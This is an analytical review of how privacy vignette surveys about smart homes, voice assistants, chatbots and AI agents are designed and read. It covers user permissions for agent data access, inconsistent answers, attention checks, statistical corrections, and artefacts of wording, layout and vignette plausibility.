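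In an exploratory comparison, recipients also reacted to the assistant, although they had not chosen to use one. When the sender was passing on someone else's information, recipients accepted fully identifiable messages 13 to 15 percentage points less often if an assistant sent them, and the more detailed anonymous messages 14 to 16 points more often. Acceptance did not change significantly among the people the information was about.

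The lack of an overall effect is uncertain. For the sender's own information, the odds of acceptance were 41 per cent lower with an assistant (95 per cent confidence interval: 66 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher). The effect on identifying details is also probably less certain than its tiny p value suggests. Nobody rated both kinds of sender, so the comparison is between two groups of about 85 people. The models also have no random slopes, so they assume that people in the same condition with the same need for privacy object equally to identifying details. If people differ in this, the standard errors are too small.

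The answers do not show a clear norm either. On average, two people who rated the same scenario in the same role and with the same kind of sender agreed on 59 per cent of the messages. Since about half of all answers were "yes", they would have agreed on about half by chance.

### Permission for an agent to use data

An agent needs access to its user's data before it can send anything, and respondents in the chatbot survey were reluctant to allow this. Tran and colleagues asked whether they would give chatbots access in exchange for more personalised answers. Average agreement was 17 out of 100 for email, 21 for their device and 35 for their search history. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month barely raised agreement. The researchers warn developers of agents not to assume that users will exchange access to their data for such benefits.

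Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about specific requests and got a much more favourable response. They had 203 Americans imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant needed data for a task, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and the respondent said yes or no to sharing each type of data. Respondents could make either answer permanent ("always share" or "never share") or limit it to the current task, in which case the assistant would have to ask again.

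The survey used vignettes but was not factorial. A language model generated tasks from a list of 21 tools in eight areas of life, and the researchers filtered its output. Each tool came with its own tasks and data, so the effects of recipient and data type cannot be separated. Respondents chose "always share" for 56 per cent of requests about entertainment and 22 per cent of requests about finance, but these figures do not establish how they would feel about a bank receiving their film preferences.

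In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers added data that the task did not require. Respondents had also selected the data they thought a task needed, so Wu and colleagues could compare their judgement with the researchers' list (figures in per cent):

| Who considered the data necessary | Either "yes" answer | "Always share" | "Never share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent and researchers | 89 | 42 | 6 |
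| Respondent only | 78 | 30 | 10 |
| Researchers only | 67 | 31 | 18 |
| Neither | 38 | 17 | 41 |

When both agreed that the data was necessary, respondents shared it 89 per cent of the time, whereas the chatbot survey's figure for email was 17 out of 100. The concrete task may explain the difference. In a general question about access, the benefit is vague, whereas refusing the assistant may mean that the tax details never arrive. The samples and the imagined technology also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

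Respondents shared data 38 per cent of the time even when neither they nor the researchers considered it necessary. Wu and colleagues call this over-permissioning and found it much more common than the opposite. The term fits only if the researchers' list of necessary data is treated as the correct answer. Respondents let an assistant use the name of an office workspace in 89 per cent of cases where the task did not need it, but they may simply not care who knows it. They withheld a child's name in 65 per cent of requests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up name would sometimes work just as well. Whether a task needs data and whether sharing it is acceptable are different questions, so a label based on one can be wrong about the other.

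Wu and colleagues also conclude that people become more cautious when an agent makes mistakes. In the 15 ordinary questions, 17 per cent of respondents never chose "always share", compared with 26 per cent in the five questions with mistakes, which involved unnecessary data. But respondents had fewer chances to choose it in five questions than in 15. The "never share" answers are stronger evidence, because 79 per cent of respondents chose that option at least once in the five questions with mistakes, compared with 68 per cent in the ordinary ones, even though they had fewer chances to do so. Still, they may have been refusing the unnecessary data without losing any trust in the agent.

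Agreement between respondents varied widely with the type of data. Judging from the standard deviations, about 98 per cent gave the same answer about their music listening history, but opinion on account credentials was split almost evenly. A single label for credentials would therefore match the views of only about half the respondents.

Respondents chose "always share" for 34 per cent of requests and "never share" for 11 per cent. In more than half of cases, they wanted the agent to ask again. Wu and colleagues left those answers out when they built a system to predict permissions. Of the 7,563 answers they kept, 69 per cent were "always share", so a system that allowed everything would score 69 per cent. Their system scored 66.9 per cent without any of a person's earlier answers and 85.1 per cent with them.

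### Whether answers about voice assistants apply to agents

Wu and colleagues argue that surveys of older voice assistants may not apply to agents, because people are likely to think differently about a system that carries out whole tasks on its own. The information flows also differ. The survey by Abdi and colleagues included a voice assistant giving its user's home address to a ride-hailing service. If a user asks an agent to get her to an appointment on time, the agent might choose the ride service, find the appointment in an email from her clinic, and send the driver her address with a note that she is a dialysis patient and may need help. The survey covers sharing the address, but not choosing the company, reading the email or sending the note.

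A survey about devices can list the data types in advance because each device handles a limited range. Abdi and colleagues used 15, whereas the tasks in the permission survey involved 142. An agent also gathers information as it works. *Capable but Careless*, a 2026 study of agents that operate a computer, notes that these agents carry information between applications and take actions that other people can see. A vignette with one sender, one data type and one recipient describes a single step of that work.

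It can also be unclear who the sender is. A smart speaker's owner can regard an uploaded recording as the manufacturer's doing, but when an agent writes to her boss, it does so on her behalf, and she may have to answer for the message. This may be why people minded identifying details more when an assistant shared them, although Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warn that the boundaries people set for human communication may not transfer to an agent.

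In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied how much an agent does without asking, which the device surveys did not do. They had 450 people use a working agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat. Participants supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know. One version of the agent needed approval for every message, another needed none, and a third asked only when it detected something sensitive.

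Participants reported less concern and more trust with the agent that asked selectively than with the one that always asked. The fully independent agent did not differ significantly from the one that always asked. The selective agent also gave people a stronger sense of control, and they were better at spotting leaks. If these results hold more widely, the acceptability of a data flow depends partly on when the agent stops to ask, and a label that omits this detail is incomplete. In a survey that Flemings and Annavaram reuse, chatbot users who ran a language model on their own machines reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often. Greater control could explain this, but these users may also have been less worried to begin with.

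Some findings from smart-home surveys probably carry over. Wu and colleagues stress that sensitivity and context still shape decisions, as they did for earlier assistants. But their respondents were imagining a future product, and their views may change with experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) covers software practitioners who had already seen agents ask for permission, but it relies on interviews and ordinary survey questions, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single detail of an information flow.

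None of the studies described here kept the data, recipient and purpose the same and varied only whether the sender was a voice assistant, an agent that asks first or an agent that acts alone. Such an experiment would be simple to design. Without it, a tester who applies voice-assistant labels to an agent is assuming that the change of sender would not affect people's answers.

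## Inconsistent answers from the same person

Suppose a respondent gives 2 out of 5 to her voice assistant sharing her shopping history with its manufacturer, and ten minutes later gives the same flow a 4. Before using either rating as a label, a tester needs to know why they differ. Four patterns are easy to confuse:

- random error, where she answers the same question differently for no lasting reason, because she misread a word, ticked the wrong box or had no firm view;
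- violation of a logical order, where she rates a flow with more protection as less acceptable than the same flow with less, for instance by accepting permanent storage but rejecting deletion after a day;
- a fixed response style, where she ticks the same column all the way down the page, whatever the rows describe;
- a real but unstated reason, where her answers look odd only because the survey never asked what she was thinking. She may distrust a company more when it promises confidentiality.

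Either random error or an unstated reason can cause an order violation. A respondent who always ticks the same column never contradicts herself, so her answers can look better than those of someone who is trying to answer carefully.

Two people can disagree and both be consistent, as when one always accepts an information flow that the other always rejects. Most vignette surveys cannot separate such lasting opinions from noise, because the error term of the mixed model contains both a respondent's slips and her settled view of a particular flow. To separate them, researchers must ask the same person about the same flow again.

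### Asking the same question twice

The best figures on this inconsistency come from conjoint experiments, which ask for choices instead of ratings. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, re-ran eight published studies, on subjects such as political candidates, immigrants and housing developments, with 3,289 Americans. Each person made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. On average, they picked the same option 77 per cent of the time (73.0 to 80.7 per cent, depending on the study), compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of the 9,472 respondents in the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

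The agreement rate gives an estimate of how often a single answer is wrong. Let q be the probability that a person picks the option she does not prefer. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − q)² + q² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

If agreement is 75 per cent, q is about 15 per cent. The formula assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, but someone who misreads "advertiser" as "adviser" both times can give the same wrong answer twice. A high agreement rate therefore shows that answers are repeatable but doesn't show that they are right.

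Calling an inconsistent answer "wrong" may also be too strong. In their supplement, Clayton and colleagues discuss probability matching, the tendency to choose an option about as often as one favours it. A person who leans 85 to 15 towards one option and chooses it 85 per cent of the time will also agree with herself about 75 per cent of the time. Repeating the question cannot show whether she has a firm preference and occasionally slips, or a weaker preference that varies from moment to moment.

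People may change their minds between tests that are a week or more apart. In a survey of 503 people, Clayton and colleagues repeated both conjoint choices and ordinary two-option questions on the same political topics about a week later. Respondents gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time on the conjoint choices and between 86.7 and 97.4 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions. The conjoint figure is close to the 77 per cent found within a single session, which suggests that most of the inconsistency is noise rather than changed opinion.

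A survey that repeats questions both within a session and weeks later can estimate random error and changes in preference separately. When Clayton and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between housing developments, repeated answers agreed 88 per cent of the time within the session and 79 per cent of the time two weeks later. If random error was equally common on both occasions, about one preference in eight must have changed over the two weeks. That estimate is rough because not everyone came back for the second round.

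These percentages do not carry over to five-point acceptability ratings. Two random ticks on a five-point scale match only 20 per cent of the time, and a change from 4 to 5 matters less than a change from 1 to 5. A better measure uses the size of the differences:

error variance = average squared difference between the two ratings ÷ 2

As an invented example, suppose half of the repeated ratings are identical, 35 per cent differ by one point and 15 per cent differ by two. The average squared difference is 0.95, so the error variance is 0.475 and a typical rating is off by about 0.7 points. If the total variance of the ratings is 1.9, a quarter of it is noise and the reliability is 0.75. Clayton and colleagues expect measurement error to be worse for ratings than for choices between two options, but did not test this.

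### What is known about home assistants

None of the smart-home, voice-assistant or bystander surveys showed a respondent the same vignette twice, so they have no repeat-reliability figures. Flemings and colleagues also know of no public data set that follows people's privacy preferences over time.

The voice-assistant answers do allow an indirect estimate, because Flemings and colleagues had language models predict answers they had held back. They first removed neutral ratings and reduced the rest to "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Their reported scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that it predicted about 88 per cent of the 5,000 answers correctly. No model can predict random errors, so these can make up at most about 12 per cent of the answers. By the formula above, respondents would have repeated their answers at least 79 per cent of the time.

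This limit applies only to random error in clear-cut answers. It excludes neutral ratings, where people are probably least certain. It also does not capture a fixed response style, because a person who always ticks the same column is easy to predict.

Clayton and colleagues offer another method for surveys without repeats. They take every pair of choices made by the same person, group the pairs by how many attributes differ, calculate how often the choices agree in each group, and fit a straight line to the results. Extending the line to zero differences gives an estimate of how often the choices would agree in a true repeat. In one housing study, the pairs differed in three to seven attributes, so the line had to extend well beyond the data, but the estimates were close to the direct measurements in all eight studies.

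Researchers could try something similar with the public data from the chatbot survey, which contain 130,500 pairs of vignettes in which the same person rated both. If the software drew each vignette independently, about 300 of those pairs should differ in a single detail and around a dozen should be exact repeats. A dozen is too few for a good direct estimate, and nobody has shown that the straight-line method works for ratings, but the attempt would require no new fieldwork.

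### Counting violations of a logical order

An order check needs no repeated vignettes, only pairs where one flow should be at least as acceptable as the other:

violation rate = pairs rated in the wrong order ÷ all pairs with a logical order

In the smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues, respondents rated all eight recipients both with and without the owner's consent, which gives eight pairs of ratings per respondent. A respondent who gives her doctor a 4 without consent and a 2 with it is inconsistent in one of those eight pairs, because consent should not make sharing less acceptable.

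As a benchmark for this rate, someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale would put 40 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, because the two ratings would be equal 20 per cent of the time and the rest would split evenly between the right and wrong order. The rate would be zero for someone who gives every vignette the same rating.

Even careful respondents sometimes violate the order, mostly where they see little difference between the flows. Suppose each rating has a 15 per cent chance of being one point too high and the same chance of being one point too low. A person whose true ratings are 3 and 4 will reverse them about 2 per cent of the time. If both true ratings are 3, she will rate a given flow above the other 23 per cent of the time. Counting only reversals of two points or more reduces that 23 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the remaining violations are less likely to be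 random error.

The method's weak point is the ranking it relies on. Consent probably makes any flow more acceptable, but other rankings depend on the situation. Flemings and colleagues give the example of a person who would rather share her social security number than her income with a parent, but the reverse with a friend. A check that assumes one fixed ranking of data types would wrongly count these answers as inconsistent.

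A respondent's own ranking can be used to check their ratings. Akcay, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *More than Meets the Eye*, studied how objects in the background of a photo, such as medicine or a tattoo, affect how private the photo seems. Their 92 participants ranked five background objects by sensitivity, then rated images containing them. The researchers used the ranking to shorten the survey, showing further combinations only for the object ranked least sensitive. The ranking could also be used to test consistency, since five objects give ten pairs in which the ratings should follow the participant's own order. A privacy survey could do the same for recipients by adding one ranking question.

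### Contradictions in the voice-assistant data

ARIEL, a system built by Flemings and colleagues, relies on this kind of order. For each user, a language model ranks data types by sensitivity, recipients by trust, and conditions by the protection they give, drawing on the user's past answers and on general norms. ARIEL then compares a new request with past requests that differ from it in exactly one detail. It infers that the user would accept the new request if she accepted a riskier one, and would reject it if she rejected a milder one. When past answers support different conclusions, ARIEL follows the majority, and if there is a tie, it asks the user to decide.

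Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors on the voice-assistant data and attributed 5 of them to contradictions in the respondent's own answers. In one, the respondent refused to let business and finance skills have her bank account details for making transactions, but accepted the same sharing when the scenario gave no purpose. Because Flemings and colleagues had removed neutral ratings, her two answers were at least two points apart on the five-point scale. They also describe a user who finds it inappropriate to share banking information that will stay confidential, but appropriate to share it without any safeguard.

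Five of the 20 sampled errors came from contradictory answers, but the share of all answers that were contradictory is much smaller. ARIEL's scores imply that it was wrong about roughly 300 of the 3,797 requests it decided, or 8 per cent. If a quarter of those errors came from contradictions, they affected about 2 per cent of the decided requests. Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be from under 1 to about 4 per cent. This estimate also leaves out contradictions that caused no error, because other past answers outvoted them or because a tie sent the request back to the user.

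Flemings and colleagues also examined 20 errors by a language model that reasoned from past answers without ARIEL's rules, and traced only one to a contradiction. This does not show that such a model handles inconsistent answers better, because it made more errors of other kinds, mostly by treating different recipients as alike. The gap between 5 and 1 could also be due to chance in samples this small.

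The respondent may have meant both of her answers about bank details. "Making transactions" implies that the skill can spend her money, whereas with no purpose stated she may have imagined it reading out her balance. Alternatively, she may have made a mistake, or the two scenarios' different layouts may have influenced her. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether such an error comes from ARIEL's reasoning or from the user's inconsistency.

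If a respondent refuses a data flow with a stated purpose but accepts the same flow without one, repeating both vignettes would help show whether the reversal was a random error. Suppose she truly accepts both flows but answers each vignette wrongly 15 per cent of the time, independently. She will then give this reversal in about 13 per cent of attempts, but twice in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. A reversal that recurs therefore probably has a cause, such as a private reason or the survey's layout. Asking her to explain the difference might reveal which.

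### Runs of identical answers and attention checks

Researchers can find people who tick one column by calculating each respondent's long string, the longest run of identical answers. In the smart-home survey, even a run of 80 across 82 flows could be sincere, because a person asked only about a sleep monitor that sends out audio of its owner might well find every version completely unacceptable. The check is more informative if the survey includes a few flows that almost nobody would rate the same way as the rest. It misses anyone who alternates between two columns.

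| Respondent | Same vignette repeated | Order violations | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with some random error | Mostly similar ratings | Few, mainly between near ties | Usually short |
| Clicks at random | Identical 20% of the time | 40% of pairs | Short |
| Ticks one column | Always identical | None | Very long |
| Has an unstated reason | Mostly similar ratings | The same ones each time | Usually short |

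No single measure separates all four, but a combination can. For example, a respondent with no order violations and a very long run of identical answers is either ticking the same column throughout or rejecting everything on principle.

The large home surveys relied on attention checks instead. Apthorpe and colleagues lost the 269 of their 2,000 respondents who failed a single check, a grid row with the instruction to select "somewhat acceptable". The voice-assistant survey included two check questions, and 268 of 2,017 people failed at least one. Both surveys lost about 13 per cent of their respondents this way.

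A single check of this kind misses some careless respondents. Someone clicking at random has a one in five chance of passing, so if all 269 who failed were clicking at random, about 67 other random clickers remained in the data. Anyone who ticked "somewhat acceptable" down the whole page also passed. If attentive respondents slip on 2 per cent of rows, the check will also wrongly exclude up to 40 of them from a survey of 2,000.

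Attention checks test whether people read instructions, which is only part of giving a consistent judgement. Clayton and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a check, and average agreement in the eight studies was still only 77 per cent. In an earlier survey of 205 people, those who passed agreed with themselves 81 per cent of the time and those who failed 69 per cent. Excluding the 76 who failed removed more than a third of the sample and raised agreement only from 76 to 81 per cent.

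Respondents also reported how often they give humorous or insincere answers in surveys. In a survey of 594 people with a retest after a week, those who said "never" still changed about one answer in five (79 per cent agreement), while agreement among the rest was 67 per cent.

### Deleting inconsistent respondents or keeping them

One repeated question is a poor basis for deleting inconsistent respondents from the data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents are careful and repeat a yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time, while the other 100 click at random and repeat it half the time. Deleting everyone who changes an answer removes 180 careful people and only 50 random clickers. Using six repeated questions and deleting anyone who repeats their answer on three or fewer removes about 66 random clickers, but also about 89 careful people.

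Deleting inconsistent respondents also changes who is in the sample. In a survey about choosing news articles, Clayton and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over repeated their choice 86 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those aged 18 to 24. If each group made up half of a sample, deleting everyone who changed an answer would raise the older group's share to 57 per cent. Women were also more consistent than men, and white respondents more consistent than Black respondents, though by smaller margins.

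Rules based on logical order carry a more serious risk, because they can remove people for holding an unusual view. In the earlier invented example, 40 per cent of people would rather share their voice recordings with the manufacturer than with their partner. A researcher who assumes that partners are always more acceptable will delete those people as inconsistent, and her rule alone will create the appearance of near-unanimous support for sharing with partners.

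Keeping everyone has its own cost, because random error makes opinion look more divided than it is. If 90 per cent of people accept a flow and 15 per cent of answers are wrong, only 78 per cent of the answers will be "acceptable". Clayton and colleagues propose correcting the total and leaving the respondents in:

true share = (observed share − q) ÷ (1 − 2q)

With an observed share of 0.78 and a q of 0.15, the formula again gives 0.90. The formula assumes that people who prefer one option make errors about as often as people who prefer the other. Clayton and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that reliability depends far more on the person choosing than on the choice. It may not hold for privacy vignettes, since people probably make fewer errors about flows they find outrageous than about borderline ones. Nobody has tested the correction on acceptability ratings.

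Comparisons between groups need a separate q for each group. The agreement rates above give a q of about 22 per cent for the younger age group and 8 per cent for the older. If 90 per cent of the younger group and 85 per cent of the older group truly accept a flow, the survey will show about 73 and 80 per cent, so the older group will wrongly appear more accepting. In the eight studies, the correction reversed the direction of about 5 per cent of the differences between groups.

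For an average rating or a majority label, it is usually better to keep inconsistent respondents, estimate the error from repeated vignettes and correct for it. Exclusions are easier to defend when the reason is unrelated to privacy opinions, such as a failed attention check, and when the researcher sets the rule in advance and publishes the results with and without it. The correction adjusts totals without identifying which answers are wrong, so it cannot fix one person's label. If a respondent has both refused and accepted nearly the same flow, a tester who wants to know what that respondent would allow has to ask again or leave the label out.

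## Effects produced by the wording and layout of scenarios

A respondent's careful, consistent answers can still mislead the researcher because of how the survey presented the scenario. Suppose she rates "your doctor" 5 when it appears directly below "an advertising company", but would have rated it 4 on a page of its own. The extra point is an artefact, meaning that it comes from the questionnaire and not from her view of the information flow. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over many respondents, artefacts push most people's answers in the same direction, so a larger sample only makes the wrong number look more precise. Repeating the question in the same layout doesn't reveal them either.

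### Contrast between the rows of a grid

Both large home surveys used grids, in which each row is a different flow and the columns are the five answers. Grids save a lot of reading. Apthorpe and colleagues fitted 82 flows into nine of them. But respondents see all the rows together and may rate each one relative to its neighbours (a contrast effect). Indefinite storage may look worse beside "if its owner has given consent" than it would alone, and consent may look better. The detail that changes from row to row will then seem to matter more than the details that stay fixed.

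Both surveys randomised the order of the rows. This stops one row from always benefiting from being first, but it doesn't remove contrast, because respondents can still see every row. To measure contrast, researchers would have to vary the layout, showing some respondents the grid and others the same flows one per page. The contrast effect would be the amount by which the gap between doctor and advertiser shrinks on separate pages. In their experiment with students, Sauer and colleagues found no difference between vignettes written as text and vignettes laid out as tables. However, each table described a single vignette, so the result is weak evidence about grids that put several flows side by side.

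A tester should prefer ratings from the layout that resembles the decision under test. An agent that receives one request for data is in much the same position as a respondent who sees one flow per page, while a settings menu that lists ten possible recipients is closer to a grid.

### A stated purpose that seems to reduce acceptance

Contrast might explain a strange result in the voice-assistant survey. Abdi and colleagues used a logistic model for companies and law enforcement to estimate how the odds of acceptance depend on the stated purpose and condition. The last column converts their coefficients into odds ratios, where the baseline is a scenario that states neither a purpose nor a condition.

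| What the scenario states | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose; the user can review or delete the data | 0 | 3.3 |
| Purpose; the data is anonymous | −0.044 | 3.2 |
| Purpose; the data stays confidential | −0.153 | 2.8 |
| Purpose; the user is notified | −0.232 | 2.6 |
| Purpose; stored only as long as necessary | −0.544 | 1.9 |
| No purpose, no condition | −1.193 | 1 |
| Purpose, no condition | −2.337 | 0.32 |

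Taken literally, the result means that explaining why a company wants the data cuts the odds of acceptance to about a third, unless the explanation comes with a safeguard. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that people are less willing to give a ride-hailing service their address when they learn that the driver needs it to find them. In the same survey, stating a purpose raised the odds of acceptance by 47 per cent when the recipients were people such as partners and neighbours.

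A difference in layout could have produced this result. When a scenario gave a company's purpose, "no condition" was one row in a grid with the five safeguards, so respondents compared it with anonymity and confidentiality. The scenario with neither purpose nor condition was a separate question whose rows were the five kinds of organisation, with no safeguards for comparison. For partners and neighbours, the grid looked the same with and without a purpose, and adding a purpose made the scenarios more acceptable.

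The words "no condition" may also have changed meaning. Next to a row that promises confidentiality, they suggest that the company will not keep the data confidential. When a scenario doesn't mention conditions at all, respondents may assume that the usual protections apply. This differs from a contrast effect because respondents are judging a different information flow.

Unpopular purposes, which may include personalised advertising, are a less likely cause, because the five rows with safeguards had the same purposes and scored better than the scenario without a safeguard. Even the weak promise to store data only as long as necessary had odds six times those of "no condition".

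Somebody may also have mixed up the labels. The rules that Abdi and colleagues mined from the same answers include one for "Without Purpose/Condition", with 77.8 per cent of ratings "unacceptable". They include none for a purpose without a condition, although the lower-rated level should have easily passed the 66 per cent threshold.

The published figures allow a rough check. Each level in the table covers the same number of flows, and about 65 per cent of all the ratings were "unacceptable". Combining these facts with the coefficients for recipients and conditions gives an expected rejection rate for each rule:

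| Rule | Expected from the model | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising agencies | 87% | 85.9% |
| Irrelevant skills | 81% | 79.7% |
| No purpose, no condition | 77% | 77.8% |
| Purpose, no condition | 91% | no rule |

The first three rows match closely, so the label "no purpose, no condition" seems to cover the same answers in the model and the rules. If Abdi and colleagues had pooled the two levels under that label, the figure would be about 84 per cent. The labels were therefore probably not swapped between the table and the list of rules. But somebody could have swapped them earlier, while coding the answers, and both analyses would then repeat the mistake.

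Swapped names alone would not explain the missing rule, because a level rejected in 91 per cent of ratings belongs at the top of the list under either name. Abdi and colleagues filtered the rules by hand, merging some that differed only in whether the scenario gave a purpose, and may have dropped this one in the process.

The survey's answers are public, so counting them for each scenario should show whether the labels are right. If they are, a new experiment could distinguish between the other two explanations. One group would rate the ride-hailing scenario with "no condition" in the full grid, another would rate it with "no condition" as the only row, and a third would rate it with no mention of conditions. Higher ratings in the second group than in the first would suggest that the neighbouring rows lower the ratings, while higher ratings in the third than in the second would suggest that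 the words "no condition" do.

The answer also affects how inconsistent the respondents seem. The person in the previous section who refused to share bank details for making transactions, but accepted the same sharing with no stated purpose, gave answers that differ in the same direction as the average. If the coefficients are right, about 25 per cent of respondents accept sending bank details to a relevant skill with neither purpose nor condition, and 10 per cent accept it with a purpose alone, so at least 15 per cent of those who rated both must have answered as she did. If the labels are swapped in the public data, which Flemings and colleagues used, she accepted the flow with a purpose and refused it without one, which is sensible. A swap would not explain the answers of the user who rejected a confidential flow but accepted one with no safeguard, since confidentiality should make a flow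 more acceptable either way.

Estimates of how much safeguards help depend on which of the same two levels is the baseline. Anonymity multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 10 compared with "purpose, no condition" and by about 3 compared with "no purpose, no condition". Layout may also partly explain why anonymity rarely had a significant effect in the smart-home survey, where respondents rated unconditional flows before seeing any safeguards.

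### Order, practice and fatigue

Apthorpe and colleagues showed everyone the unconditional grid first so that the conditions would not influence those ratings. But this meant respondents gave all their unconditional ratings on the first page, while still getting used to the task, and all their conditional ratings later. The estimated effect of a condition therefore includes any change in how people answer as they go along. Moving the unconditional grid to a random position for a fifth of respondents would show how large that change is.

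People answer differently as a survey goes on. In *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples*, Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011) describe an earlier study of students whose answers became more consistent over the first vignettes and less consistent later. This pattern is consistent with people first learning the task and then tiring of it. In their own study, they asked 1,634 German adults whether the earnings of invented employees were fair, randomly varying the number of vignettes (10, 20 or 30) and the number of details in each (5, 8 or 12).

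Respondents with less education answered less consistently when they had many vignettes to rate. Extra details reduced consistency only when there were also many vignettes. Only 17 people quit during the vignettes, so a low dropout rate does not prove that a task is easy. In a conference paper on fatigue, Hinz and Sauer (2010) advise giving the general population fewer vignettes than students.

Fatigue can also look like a difference in values. If less educated respondents stop reading closely after the fifteenth vignette, the recipient will seem to matter less to them, and a researcher may conclude that they care less about who gets their data. Random order spreads fatigue evenly over the scenarios, so it doesn't bias comparisons between recipients, but fatigue still weakens every effect. Researchers can check for this by estimating the effects separately for the early, middle and late vignettes,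 and if the effects shrink as the survey goes on, it was too long.

### Vague terms

The smart-home survey includes "its owner's immediate family" as a recipient, and Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could take this to mean anything from the people they live with to a large extended family. The interpretation could matter a lot, since in Abdi and colleagues' model of the voice-assistant survey, the odds of acceptance were 3.8 times higher for partners than for siblings. If a married respondent pictures her husband and a single respondent pictures his brother, they are rating different information flows, and part of their apparent disagreement is about what "family" means.

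Device names raise the same problem, since respondents might take "a thermostat" to mean a product that learns its owner's habits or a simple one that doesn't. Apthorpe and colleagues tested for this by comparing the generic devices with "a personal assistant (e.g. Amazon Echo)", the only device they described with a brand example. The standard deviation of ratings for the personal assistant was within 0.02 points of those for the other devices, which they take as a sign that generic names did not add much variation.

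The test is too weak to show this, because most of the spread in ratings comes from differences of opinion. Suppose the standard deviation would be 1.3 if everyone pictured the same thermostat. If half of the respondents instead picture a more intrusive model and rate it half a point lower, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.32, a barely noticeable change.

Researchers usually replace a broad term with more specific ones, such as "your partner" or "your sister", but this adds levels. When that is impractical, they can ask respondents at the end whom or what they had in mind, and check whether people with different interpretations gave different ratings.

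### Details that respondents fill in

Even with precise terms, a scenario leaves things out, and respondents guess them from what it mentions. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows why this undermines comparisons between scenarios. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent if changing one detail leaves respondents' beliefs about the background unchanged, but those beliefs often change too. For example, when a survey calls an invented country "a democracy", respondents also change their beliefs about where it is. A difference in their answers may then be due to the country's supposed location rather than its form of government.

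The recipient named in a privacy scenario leads respondents to assume details that the scenario leaves out. If a scenario sends a sleep record to "your doctor" without giving a reason, most people will assume that the doctor wants to treat them and will keep the record confidential. If the record goes to "an advertising company", they will assume neither. The measured effect of the recipient then includes the effects of the purpose and confidentiality that respondents assumed.

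Whether this is an artefact depends on what the researcher wants to know. The rating is fine for studying how people react to a doctor's request given without further details, since their assumptions about doctors are part of the reaction. It is misleading when a tester uses it to label a fully described flow, such as one in which a doctor wants the sleep record for a marketing study.

The obvious remedy is to state the background details. According to a summary of Dafoe and colleagues' work, this reduces differences in beliefs about the stated details and closely related ones, but not about the rest. If a scenario states that both the doctor and the advertiser want the data for research, respondents may still assume that the doctor will store it more securely. Another remedy is to build a chance event into the story. A vignette could explain that a software fault sent the recording to one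 of two contractors at random, so respondents could not infer anything else about the situation from who received it. Dafoe and colleagues find that this can reduce differences in all background beliefs but creates other complications. For example, respondents may find a flow caused by a fault unacceptable whoever receives the data.

A researcher can also measure the assumptions directly by asking respondents, after a few vignettes, why they think the recipient wanted the data and whether the recipient would pass it on. If the answers differ sharply between the doctor and the advertiser, those assumptions explain part of the recipient effect.

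### Implausible combinations and too many details

Each detail added to a vignette gives respondents more to read and may conflict with the other details. Sauer and colleagues expected respondents to have trouble with the vignettes that had 12 details, because people can hold only about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. They also note that very short vignettes can be demanding, because respondents have to supply what is missing.

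Auspurg and colleagues found that complex vignettes, like implausible ones, lead people to weigh fewer details. The effects of the details shrink, but the answers remain as consistent as before, so the problem is hard to detect with a consistency check. For example, a respondent who ignores the recipient and rates every vignette by whether there was consent will pass the check easily, and the researcher will conclude that the recipient doesn't matter to that respondent.

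*Complexity, learning effects, and plausibility of vignettes in factorial surveys* (Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, 2009), an English working paper on the same research, adds that people neglect the details that clash. If a survey describes a doctor without a university degree, respondents disregard the occupation or the degree, and their judgement is artificial. Sauer and colleagues excluded such cases from the earnings survey, but exclusion leaves some factors correlated. A compromise is to keep a few odd combinations, ask separate raters how believable each vignette is, and test whether the effects grow when the analysis leaves out the least believable ones.

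### The missing effect of the recipient in the chatbot survey

The chatbot survey by Tran and colleagues is the clearest case where these artefacts could change a conclusion. It detected effects of safeguards but none of the recipient or the purpose, and several features of its design could have hidden a real effect of the recipient.

The survey software drew all seven details of each vignette independently, so a vignette can have a hospital receiving someone's chats to fight terrorism, or a charitable foundation using them to personalise advertising. Of the eight purposes, only assessing mental health is an obvious task for a hospital. If people trust hospitals more only for that purpose, the advantage would apply to one hospital vignette in eight. An average difference between recipients has to reach about 2.2 points to be statistically significant in this survey, so an advantage of up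 to 17 points on the 100-point scale could go undetected.

On this explanation, the null result is roughly what contextual integrity predicts, since a hospital acting outside its role has no special claim to the data. Respondents may also have stopped paying attention to recipients and purposes after seeing a few absurd pairs, as Auspurg and colleagues' findings suggest. But the details about anonymity and identifying information often clash too, and each had a detectable effect on at least one of the two ratings, so neglect of clashing details cannot fully explain the null result.

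The order of the sentences is another possible cause. Every vignette began with one sentence giving the recipient, location and purpose, followed by one describing the conversations, then one each on consent, anonymity and identifying details. The three details with detectable effects were the last three that respondents read before giving their ratings. The order never changed, so these effects may have arisen because people paid more attention to the end of the paragraph.

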